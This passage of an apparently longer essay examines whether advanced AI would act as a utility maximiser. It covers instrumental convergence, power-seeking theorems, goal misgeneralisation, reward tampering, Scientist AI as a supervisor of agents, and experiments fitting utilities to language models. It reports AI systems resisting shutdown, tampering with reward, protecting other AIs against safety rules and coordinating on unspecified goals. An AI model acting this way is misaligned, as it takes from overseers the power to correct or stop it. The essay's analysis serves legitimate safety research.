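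We can test a utility function by putting the robot in new situations, such as under a falling shelf, much as Kenton and colleagues' causal test changes the effects of a system's actions. Such tests can't refute Shah's function, which already covers every situation an experimenter could create, but they can refute a function written down beforehand. For example, if the robot stays under the shelf, it is not maximising its number of twitches. If a proposed function correctly predicted how a robot responded to falling shelves, loose wires and jammed joints, we would have some reason to trust its predictions in the next emergency. The claim that an AGI maximises a utility function therefore predicts nothing, and can't be wrong, unless it specifies the function or limits it to a particular family.

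Bales similarly concludes that, at least sometimes, it is more important to work out what sort of goals an AGI will have, if any, than to model how it makes decisions. According to Riley Harris's summary of the paper, one of the claims Bales rejects is that we can predict the behaviour of expected-utility maximisers.

A system's goals can matter more to its behaviour than whether it maximises expected utility perfectly. For example, two systems might both calculate expected utility without error, but one assigns a utility of 1 to finishing a bridge by Friday, and the other assigns a utility of 1 to being switched off by Friday. If a technician tries to switch them off on Wednesday, the first has a reason to stop her, and the second has a reason to let her. A third system that also has the goal of finishing the bridge, but follows rules of thumb with a few gaps and inconsistencies, would probably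 behave more like the first system than the second would.

### Instrumental goals

Bostrom described three ways to predict what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would do. If its designers can give it the goal they choose, we can ask which goal they would choose. If they make it by copying a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives. If neither approach works, we can still look for things that would help it achieve almost any goal.

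The third approach relies on instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it reach some further goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would be useful across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He thought such forecasts would be more reliable for more intelligent agents, because such agents are more likely to notice what would help them.

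Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" in *The Basic AI Drives*. Bostrom thought the word was misleading because it suggests an urge that the agent has to resist. Nobody would say that people have a drive to file tax returns, even though most people in modern societies do, and filing keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with almost anything else they want.

Continuing to operate is the best-known example, and it was Russell's coffee robot's reason for pressing the button. Resources such as money, electricity and computing power are also useful for many goals. How much each helps depends on the goal. A system whose only goal was to answer the current question within a second would gain little from still running tomorrow.

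An agent also has a reason to keep its final goals, and Bostrom thought that for software, keeping them might be more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself to another machine may lose nothing when someone turns off the first one, provided the copy has the same goal. So a forecaster could be right about instrumental goals and still be wrong to expect an AGI to protect its hardware, because the AGI might let people shut down one machine if it was already running on another.

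None of this applies to the twitching robot, which maximises a utility function but would never do anything to get or keep batteries. Instrumental goals therefore depend on the premise Shah said was missing, that the agent cares about some result and will change its actions to bring it about.

### Counting the options

We can make a forecast about an agent's behaviour even when we don't know its goals. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The first leads to a choice between outcomes X and Y, and the second leads only to Z. Since we don't know what the agent wants, we draw the utilities of X, Y and Z independently from a single continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and the six possible rankings are equally likely.

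| Ranking, best first | Door the agent chooses |
|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | First |
| X, Z, Y | First |
| Y, X, Z | First |
| Y, Z, X | First |
| Z, X, Y | Second |
| Z, Y, X | Second |

The best outcome lies behind the first door in four of the six rankings, so the agent chooses that door with probability 2/3. If the first door kept m outcomes available and the second kept n, the probability would be m / (m + n). A system with 99 outcomes available if it stays on and one if it shuts down would choose to stay on with probability 99%.

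The two-thirds figure describes our uncertainty about the agent, not a tendency within it. An agent that likes Z best will take the second door every time. The figure also depends on the assumptions. In the table below, the utilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, except where noted.

| Change to the example | Probability of choosing the first door |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| The agent always values X and Y equally | 50% |
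| A coin toss decides between X and Y | 50% |
| Going through the first door costs 0.2 in utility | 47% |
| Training has added 0.5 to the utility of Z | 21% |

The second row concerns how we count outcomes. Suppose that X is tea in a blue cup, Y is tea in a red cup, and Z is coffee. If the agent doesn't care about cups, the first door offers it only one distinct outcome, tea. If we instead divide coffee into four kinds and draw a separate utility for each, the agent chooses the first door with probability only 1/3. This is the same problem Ngo raised. The universe doesn't come divided into outcomes, so a forecaster who counts them needs some idea of which differences the agent cares about.

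The coin toss shows that extra possibilities don't help unless the agent can choose among them. The last two rows are more relevant to safety. Keeping options open usually has a drawback, and a drawback worth a fifth of the whole range of utilities is enough to make the second door slightly more likely. Developers who train a system to accept being turned off are trying to raise the value it places on that outcome, as in the last row.

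### Whether agents would seek power by default

Many of the proposed instrumental goals are forms of power, and philosophers have recently asked whether power itself is one. Gallow (2024) argued that some instrumental goals are convergent but that the case for power was lacking. Thorstad (2024) argued that theorems about power-seeking in reinforcement learning do not show what their supporters claim. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) responded to these criticisms by looking for a version of the claim about power that he could prove.

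Tarsney imagines an agent moving through a series of choices and chance events to one of many possible final outcomes. The agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over those outcomes. He assumes that it maximises expected utility, although he doubts the money-pump arguments that an AGI would do so. Its utility function is drawn at random under three conditions. Every outcome is equally likely to get a given utility, every region of possible utility functions has a positive probability, and the agent is practically certain not to value all outcomes equally.

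The first condition, symmetry, is weaker than assuming that each utility is drawn independently. It still gives two-thirds in the original example with the doors, as long as there are no ties. Symmetry fails in the rows about cups and training, because there we know something that distinguishes one outcome from another.

Tarsney's clearest results are about choices between two situations, one of which offers all the options of the other and more. A random agent is more likely than not to choose the situation with more options. If the extra options would let the agent do better whatever it wanted, it is practically certain to choose them and will even accept a small enough risk to get them. Survival comes close to the first case, because an agent that stays alive can usually get the results of its own death by doing nothing. Free information does too, because the agent can ignore it. Money,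 energy and computing power come closer to the second case, though Tarsney says that this takes considerable idealisation.

Real choices are rarely so simple, because almost every action closes off something. To cover more of them, Tarsney also compares sets of options by size, whichever outcomes they contain. Having the larger set is then no longer enough to make an option more likely. In one of his examples, the first action gives a 1/2 chance of X, a 1/3 chance of Y and a 1/6 chance of Z. The other action lets the agent choose between two lotteries:

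- a 1/3 chance of X, a 1/2 chance of Y and a 1/6 chance of Z
- a 1/6 chance of X, a 2/3 chance of Y and a 1/6 chance of Z

The second action offers more choice, but an agent that prefers X to Y will take the first, and one that prefers Y to X will take the second. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so the extra lottery doesn't make it more likely to take the second action. But Tarsney found a stricter way of comparing sizes under which a random agent is always more likely to choose the option with more power.

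He also proved that no ranking of all situations by power could work for all the random agents he allows. A four-outcome version of his proof shows why. One action lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. The other action lets it raise any one outcome to a 1/2 chance, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
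|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants the best possible chance of the one good outcome. No single ranking of the actions by how much power they give predicts what both agents will choose. Even if we have no idea which outcomes the agent likes, the probability of either action could be close to 0 or close to 1, depending on which kind of agent we think is more common.

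These difficulties matter less if an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every expected-utility maximiser would find absolute power at least as good as any other situation, and near-absolute power almost as good. Tarsney therefore thinks the argument is more predictive for an AI that could plausibly overpower everyone else than for one among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things the agent may want, such as a quiet life.

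An agent can gain power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from anyone else. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any one friend's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, so anyone who forecasts that an AGI would disempower people also needs a reason to expect such a conflict.

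An agent might also dislike seeking power for its own sake. Tarsney suggests that if we knew nothing about its preferences, we should think it equally likely to be attracted to power, so it could still lean towards power on balance. But developers don't choose preferences at random, and they can try to train an agent to have this dislike. Tarsney says that he has given no argument for treating the goals of real AI systems as random, and he is unsure how hard it will be to remove unwanted tendencies. He adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

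His results support a modest version of Omohundro's and Bostrom's forecast. If an agent cares about outcomes, we should expect it to take extra control when doing so requires little sacrifice and keeps its other options open. When control requires a large sacrifice, we need to know how much the agent would gain from it, which depends on its goals.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Chess ratings put a number on the kind of confidence Yudkowsky had that Kasparov would win, whatever his moves. Under the widely used Elo system, a player's expected score against an opponent, counting a draw as half a point, is

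1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's lead in rating points. With a lead of 400 points, the expected score is about 0.91. The formula contains nothing about openings or tactics. It works because both players are trying to win and their past results show how good they are at it.

Meteorologists forecast a storm differently. They measure the pressure, temperature, moisture and wind, then use the laws of physics to calculate what the air will do over the next few minutes. They repeat the calculation until they reach the day they are interested in. They predict where the storm will make landfall by calculating its path, without asking where it is trying to go.

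A small error in a storm's position tonight can become a large error in the forecast of where it comes ashore. But someone who wrongly guesses Kasparov's tenth move can be just as confident that Kasparov will win, because he will choose his eleventh move to suit the actual position.

We can also sometimes predict the result of a natural process without predicting its path. July in London will almost certainly be warmer than January, whatever the weather on any given day. The prediction that Kasparov will win is special because it accounts for an opponent who is actively trying to prevent that result.

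Such predictions depend on identifying the agent's goal correctly. If Kasparov were letting a child win at chess, someone who assumed he was trying to win would confidently predict the wrong result, and his skill would help him lose convincingly. Similarly, if we know only that an AGI is highly capable, we can predict that it will probably achieve its goals, but not whether those goals include resisting us.

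## Whether design, training and competition would produce such an agent

Whether an AGI has goals, and what they are, will depend on how people build it. Developers now usually choose a training procedure, run it, and test the result to find out what the system will do, rather than writing its goals by hand.

### Training objective, internal goal and fitted utility

Suppose developers train a robot to deliver parcels. A program scores the robot 1 when it leaves a parcel at the right house and 0 when it doesn't, and adjusts the robot's settings to raise its average score. This score, the training objective, is part of the developers' program, and the robot may contain nothing that corresponds to it. The robot may instead contain an internal goal, a representation of some outcome that it uses to choose between actions. An onlooker could also fit a utility function to the robot's behaviour,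 which Shah showed is always possible.

People sometimes call each of these "the AI's utility function", but they can come apart. Suppose every customer in the training area had a red front door. At least three internal goals would have earned the robot a perfect score:

| Internal goal | If a customer has a blue door | If the robot can reach the computer that keeps its score |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel at the right house | Delivers correctly | Leaves it alone |
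| Parcel at a red door | Delivers to the wrong house | Leaves it alone |
| High score | Delivers correctly while the scoring continues | May change the score |

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like the red door, in which a system behaves as intended during training and safety tests but pursues a different goal after its release. The developers in that example rewarded the right thing, and they would not have found the problem by fitting a utility function to the training runs, because functions for all three goals fit those runs equally well.

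Human evolution is the usual example. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who left the most surviving descendants, but it did not give them a desire to leave as many as possible. It gave them hunger, sexual desire and affection for children, which usually led to more surviving descendants in the conditions they lived in. Contraception now lets people satisfy sexual desire without having children. Many people who use it know why sexual desire evolved, and they don't see this as a reason to have more children.

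*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes such feelings as stand-ins for natural selection. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can poison it. The stand-ins sometimes fail, as when a sweet fruit is poisonous, but natural selection eliminates organisms that keep making the same mistake. Developers can work much faster. Once they notice the problem with red doors, they can add blue ones and retrain the robot. But they can correct only errors they notice or their training examples happen to expose.

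The gap between the training objective and the internal goal may also be small. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) points out that programs trained on photographs of faces hardly ever produce a face without a nose, and suggests that an AI might learn human values about as well. She accepts that this would not be reassuring if training had produced a system that only pretended to have the goal its developers wanted.

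### Whether a system trained with reward wants reward

In reinforcement learning, researchers call the score a reward, and people often assume that a system trained to maximise reward must want it. The training procedure doesn't require this. Take a very simple system that turns left or right at a junction. It stores a single number, θ, and turns left with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

At first θ is 0, so p is 50%. One standard training rule changes θ after each left turn by adding

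learning rate × reward × (1 − p)

With a learning rate of 1 and a reward of 1 for turning left, the first left turn raises θ to 0.5 and p to 62%. The second raises θ to about 0.88 and p to 71%. The system now tends to turn left, but no part of it represents reward. The reward determined how the training program changed the system, much as differences in survival determined which genes spread.

A more capable system could still come to value reward. If it can work out how its developers score it, "get a high score" is a goal that training will never penalise, whereas "deliver to red doors" fails as soon as a delivery has to go to a blue door. Bengio and colleagues warn that such a system might tamper with its reward. They cite a theoretical result that a system maximising reward does best, where feasible, by seizing control of the reward and protecting itself. They also report that a leading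 developer has seen a model try unsuccessfully to tamper. But the theoretical result applies to a system that already values reward, so it doesn't show that training will produce one.

Training can also produce a system that plans. A small network that has to solve a million mazes can't memorise a route through each one, but it might learn a general method of searching for the exit. Any such search needs a standard for comparing results, and that standard would work as an internal goal. If the exit was in the top right corner of every training maze, the system might learn to search for that corner instead of the exit. In a maze with the exit elsewhere, the system would then go efficiently to the wrong place. AI safety researchers call a trained system that searches in this way a mesa-optimiser, to distinguish it from the training procedure, which also optimises.

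Learning from human writing may also give models goals that nobody chose. Some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, which doesn't seem to help with their users' tasks. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitated human drives could explain this behaviour.

### Pressure towards coherence

Goals that arise in these ways could be vague or conflicting. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues that a system with such goals would tend to become more consistent, even though no theorem requires it. The system might notice the conflict and revise its own preferences. Its makers might revise them, or keep only the systems that work better. Coherent systems might also outcompete incoherent ones.

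Grace imagines an assistant that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to pay $7 for one that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for roughly what $5 would have bought. The assistant might have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases, but if it prefers more money to less and just weighed its preferences differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change.

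This argument assumes that a system's preferences are distinct from its behaviour. Grace compares two parked cars. In the first, a couple are happily chatting. In the second, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. We expect the second car to drive off once the couple settle their argument. A robot might similarly be twitching because it has conflicting urges, and its behaviour would change if it could resolve them.

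She also thinks these changes would usually make a system more goal-directed. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen is more likely to settle on about twelve than to develop a taste for some exact sequence of trades. It will also waste less, unlike a company that keeps hiring chief executives who reverse their predecessors' policies.

Shah agreed with much of this. He accepted that if an agent already cares about fairly simple things, coherence arguments do suggest that it will pursue them more consistently. His objection was to an earlier step, the inference from "this system is intelligent" to "this system cares about something". He thought that even a superintelligent expert system, a program that answers questions using specialists' knowledge, might not care about anything. Grace accepted that the pressure probably doesn't affect a system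 with no goals.

Ngo objected that nobody has explained what it means for a real system to have the preferences Grace describes. He compared utility to the health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. We could prove theorems about health points, and real people die if they suffer enough damage, but the concept does little to explain how a liver works. A commenter replied that health points would be very useful to doctors deciding whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but thought an engineer who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would do badly.

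His objection is strongest against the idea that a system would correct itself, because self-correction depends on what happens inside the system. It matters less when the makers correct it. The user of the gym assistant wants to save a dollar a week, so they have a reason to get the assistant fixed or replace it whether or not it has real preferences.

Nobody knows how strong any of these pressures are. Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. Self-correction can also fail to make an agent coherent. In an example from her 2022 essay, an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it has been inconsistent about oranges and lowers their value to that of pears. It now prefers bananas to oranges, and its preferences are still circular.

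### How much goal-directedness buyers want

Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for a system that pushes towards some outcome without maximising a utility function. She thinks every real agent is a pseudo-agent, because exact maximisation takes too much computation, but some come much closer to it than others. An ordinary thermostat is far from maximising. A system would be much closer if it kept a room at 68 degrees by any worthwhile means, including funding research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire.

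Someone who wants a warm room doesn't need an AI that would build a mining empire. Grace imagines a household robot that keeps a house tidy by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It wouldn't look for new ways to tidy, and nothing in it would push it to become more coherent. She also notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways. If utility maximisers are as dangerous as many AI safety writers think, customers have a reason to buy something weaker.

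Heylighen is even more optimistic. Like Pinker, he traces the urge to dominate to natural selection, and he expects AI systems to be submissive because people select them for their usefulness. Bengio and colleagues expect competition between companies and between countries to select for more autonomous, and therefore more dangerous, systems. A system can be useful because it needs little supervision, so these forecasts conflict less than they appear to. For example, a robot that follows fixed rules is no help when a hallway floods, and some customers will pay for one that can work out what to do. Grace also expects the market to produce more agency than is best for society, because some of the harm will fall on people who didn't buy the system.

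### AI that only answers questions

Developers could also build AI systems that only advise people and leave the decisions to them. Karnofsky (2012) called this tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why the charity evaluator GiveWell didn't recommend the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AGI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. We could fit a utility function to what it does, but nothing in its design would lead it to trick the driver into following its advice.

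According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains the calculation to its user. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. Karnofsky thought that practically all software could already work this way, and that tool AI should be our default picture of AGI.

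Some commenters on his post were doubtful. One pointed out that people might follow a long and complicated plan without understanding what it would do. A systems administrator described routinely writing programs to answer a question and, once the answers were reliable, letting the programs act with as little human input as possible.

In 2016, Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition would push everyone towards removing people from decisions. If a decision takes ten minutes, five for the software and five for the person who checks it, even infinitely fast software can only reduce the total to five. Going any faster requires removing the person, who may no longer be adding much. In advanced chess, where people play in partnership with computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, teams were increasingly winning because the opposing human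 had made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose its next experiment will often learn more than one limited to a fixed set of results. An agent can match any tool by only answering questions, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

This shows that the best agent would perform at least as well as the best tool, but not that it would be as safe. Many of the useful choices Gwern describes also don't require a goal in the outside world. For example, he counts it as an action when a network chooses which part of an image to examine. A system could do this very well without preferring any particular future for the world.

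In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler suggested another way to get general abilities without a single general agent. He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each with a limited task such as translating a document or testing a program. Some services would help develop new ones, so the collection could keep gaining abilities without containing one system that pursued its own long-term goals. Similarly, a car factory can build a car even though no single machine in it can. But a customer with a complicated project may prefer to give all of it to one system, which would need to plan and coordinate much as an agent does.

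### Scientist AI and the market for agents

In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues proposed a more detailed design for a non-agentic system, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, taking into account how probable each theory is. Scientist AI could also supervise agents. For example, if an agent's owner would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm, and Scientist AI estimated a 1 in 200 chance for a proposed action, the owner's software would block the action.

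A system that only makes predictions can still affect the world. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win an election may help her win. To avoid this, Scientist AI could make predictions about an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, 2026) sets out how to train an AI to make predictions without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop this kind of AI, explains the method in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The system learns to distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true", so that it can explain what people write without adopting their goals. The training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions.

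The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm despite the safeguards around it. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training directly encourages that. But the proof assumes, among other things, that dangerous predictors are rare among those the training could produce, and anyone who doubts this can reject the conclusion.

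The proof also covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal, following its advice and telling it what happened. This would put back the step that Karnofsky wanted programmers to leave out.

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. The commercial incentives are far larger. Bengio and colleagues cite Russell's estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion. In January 2026, Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* reported Bengio's view that most leading laboratories were still betting on autonomous agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs. In September, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating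 and coordinating?* asked why agents had recently worked together towards goals that nobody had specified.

That month, *AI Safety* described Scientist AI as part of a larger safety system, in which it would supervise agents that might propose, for example, to install a software patch. So far Gwern has been right about where the market is heading. But demand for systems that can act without supervision is not the same as demand for systems that maximise a utility function.

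### Whether anything could maximise utility

Heylighen thinks no company could build a strict utility maximiser, even if it wanted to. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of moves to compare. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could evaluate all the possibilities in either case. An AI that tried to eliminate every obstacle to its goal would have to consider hurricanes, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, as well as how its precautions affect one another. For example, replacing wood with metal prevents termite damage, but metal can rust.

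Heylighen argues that animals avoid this problem because evolution gave them many separate and partly conflicting values, which direct their attention to whatever matters at the moment. In his view, language models pick up something similar from human writing, which limits them to plausible next steps. He thinks there is no chance that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would suggest using people as raw material.

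But the calculation about chess also applies to chess programs, which easily beat the best human players by exploring only promising moves. A program that considers all 30 moves at each of the next four turns has to compare 810,000 lines of play, but one that considers only the three most promising moves at each turn has to compare 81. It may miss the best move, but we can still predict that it will usually win.

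An agent can also sometimes find a good plan without considering most of the possibilities. If it picks the best of 300 random plans, the chance that this plan is in the top 1% is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, whether there are a million plans or 10⁸⁸. Random sampling doesn't help if only one plan in a billion is any good, as is often the case in chess. The agent then needs a way to come up with promising plans, and Heylighen is right that it has to rely on what it has learned about which things matter.

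His argument therefore rules out a machine that compares every possibility, but warnings about AGI don't depend on such a machine. An agent can notice a technician reaching for the off switch without listing every possible obstacle. But it won't disable the switch if it never considers doing so, even if that would serve its goal. Which plans it considers will depend on its training.

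## Choice experiments on people and language models

People are the only general intelligence that researchers have long been able to study, and many make choices that no utility function over money can fit. The best-known example is a pair of choices that Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s.

### The Allais choices

Suppose you can choose between £1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. If the choice is instead between an 11% chance of £1 million and a 10% chance of £5 million, many of the same people take the chance of £5 million, since the odds are almost as good and the prize is much bigger.

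Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, £1 million and £5 million. An expected-utility maximiser who takes the certain million must have

u(1) > 0.89 × u(1) + 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 × u(1) from both sides gives

0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0)

If the same person prefers the 10% chance of £5 million, then

0.10 × u(5) + 0.90 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1) + 0.89 × u(0)

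Subtracting 0.89 × u(0) from both sides gives

0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1)

This contradicts the result from the first choice, whatever the three utilities are. The reason is easier to see if we represent the chances as 100 numbered tickets, one of which will be drawn.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain million | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| Gamble | Nothing | £5m | £1m |
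| 11% chance of £1m | £1m | £1m | Nothing |
| 10% chance of £5m | Nothing | £5m | Nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option you take, so by the independence axiom they shouldn't affect your decision. The first eleven tickets are the same in both choices.

General intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will maximise expected utility over money. But this is weak evidence about how an AGI would choose, because an AGI might notice the conflict and remove it, as Leonard Savage did. He made both choices at first, then reversed one after setting out the tickets.

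We can also keep the theory by describing the outcomes differently. Someone who gambles and gets nothing also knows that she gave up a certain million. Suppose £1 million is worth 1 to her, £5 million is worth 1.2, and nothing is worth 0, but nothing after giving up a certain million is worth −2. The gamble is then worth 0.89 + 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.99, so she takes the certain million, and she still prefers the 10% chance of £5 million (0.12) to the 11% chance of £1 million (0.11). This is a reasonable account of regret, but if we can add a new outcome whenever a choice doesn't fit, the theory fits every possible choice, as Shah's utility function does.

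Another option is to weaken the rule for combining probabilities and utilities. Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, mentions the philosopher Lara Buchak's rule, which adds a function for the agent's attitude to risk. The rule starts with the utility of the worst prize and adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose a cautious person squares those probabilities and values nothing, £1 million and £5 million at 0, 1 and 2. The certain million is worth 1, and the gamble is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1, or about 0.99. In the other choice, the £5 million option is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, and the £1 million option is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121. This person therefore prefers the certain million in the first choice and the £5 million option in the second, which is the pattern Allais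 described.

Elliott's own theorem covers agents who may have inconsistent credences, miss logical consequences, and maximise expected utility only for a limited class of gambles. Its axioms apply to only some of an agent's preferences, so Elliott acknowledges that it is less useful for explaining or predicting the rest. A forecaster treating an AGI as this kind of agent would first have to find out which gambles the theorem covers.

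### Fitting a utility function to paired choices

People and language models both sometimes give different answers when asked the same question twice. Researchers therefore usually estimate utilities from how often a chooser picks each option. In the logistic model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))))

This is the Elo formula for chess on a different scale, with options in place of players. A computer searches for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. The zero point is arbitrary, so the forum post *do llms have stable preferences*, which rates tasks this way, assigns declining the task a utility of 0.

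Suppose a language model picks A over B 80% of the time, and B over C 80% of the time. Each of these preferences has odds of 4 to 1. In the logistic model the odds multiply, so the odds of picking A over C should be 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the language model picked A over C only 60% of the time, over enough trials to rule out chance, that would be evidence against a single scale of utility.

A Thurstonian model, which is more flexible, gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with its own average and spread. It assumes that the chooser draws a value from each curve and picks the outcome with the higher value. Changing the spreads can change the prediction for A over C, but can't bring it below 80%. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a chance that the language model picks at random, but this would affect all three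 comparisons, so A should still beat C at least as often as it beats B.

Researchers usually test a fitted function by checking whether it predicts choices they held back from the fitting. If they score only which option is chosen more often, the 60% result would count as a success, because A is still chosen more often than C. High accuracy on held-back choices is therefore better evidence for a consistent ranking than for the exact distances between outcomes.

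### Utility Engineering

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They generally asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options, then fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers.

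More capable models gave more consistent answers. One test measured how often preferences among sets of three outcomes were circular. Choosing at random within each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of the sets, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately for larger models.

To test expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues asked about lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They compared the utility each model gave to the lottery with the average utility of its prizes. They also used events with no stated odds, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, whose utility should be about the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. In both tests, the gap was smaller in more capable models. For the events without stated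 odds, the correlation between the gap and a model's score on a general knowledge test was about −0.68. This is a trend across models, and the remaining errors could still lead even the best model to make Allais's choices.

Another test used 20 simple scenarios in which a starting situation led to a good or bad result with some probability, such as 70% from one situation and 20% from another. Larger models tended to value the situations according to their likely results. This pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic, for example when hard work reduced the chance of promotion. The models therefore seem to have ranked familiar situations by their usual results, without working out the value of a situation whose results were unusual. An agent that reasoned from its goals should be able to value both kinds of situation.

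Greater capability did not make the models more like ideal maximisers in every way. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, and found that the larger models discounted the future hyperbolically, as people often do. Suppose a chooser divides each sum by 1 + 0.1 × the number of months until payment. It will take $1,000 now over $1,500 in six months, which it values at $938. But it will prefer $1,500 in 66 months to $1,000 in 60 months, because it values them at $197 and $143. If it applies the same rule five years later, it will switch to the $1,000. A constant discount rate would not produce this reversal, so these models may have picked up a human inconsistency along with human knowledge.

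The results that drew the most attention were about the value of lives. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers did not ask it about that trade directly, but fitted a curve of the form *a* × ln(*N*) + *b* to its utilities for saving *N* people from each country, then calculated which numbers of people had equal utility. If *a* is the same for both countries, a difference of 2.3 × *a* in *b* produces a tenfold exchange rate. If a model's answers depend little on how many people it saves, *a* will be small, and a slight preference for one country will look like an enormous difference in the value of a life.

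### Order, wording and forced choice

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option came first. It chose the money in either order when the sum was $10,000, and the car in either order when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the model expressed indifference in a forced choice by always answering "A", the first option. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which made the fitted utilities more accurate.

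But a 50–50 split could also mean that the model has a preferential gap, like Thornley's chooser with the egg and the album. A small bonus, such as an extra $100, would help distinguish these explanations, but a jump from $3,000 to $10,000 is too large to do so. Forced choice also prevents a model from answering that it has no preference, so it is a poor test of whether the model's preferences are complete.

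Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their results held under changes that should not matter, including seven languages, typing errors, different labels for the options and long stretches of unrelated code. GPT-4o and its smaller version gave similar rankings throughout. Changes to a choice's social or personal meaning have larger effects. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models split money equally in simple sharing games and appeared to dislike inequality more than people do in similar experiments. When the researchers hid the social context, the models' choices changed.

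*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports a similar effect in shopping. Every model it tested was more likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure rather than for practical use, and the average model was more than twice as likely. Some of this is sensible, because a treat and a routine purchase serve different purposes. Paying with a gift card instead of from a current account had the smallest effect of any cue, raising the rate of premium choices by 36%, but this effect is harder to justify because the buyer gets the same product.

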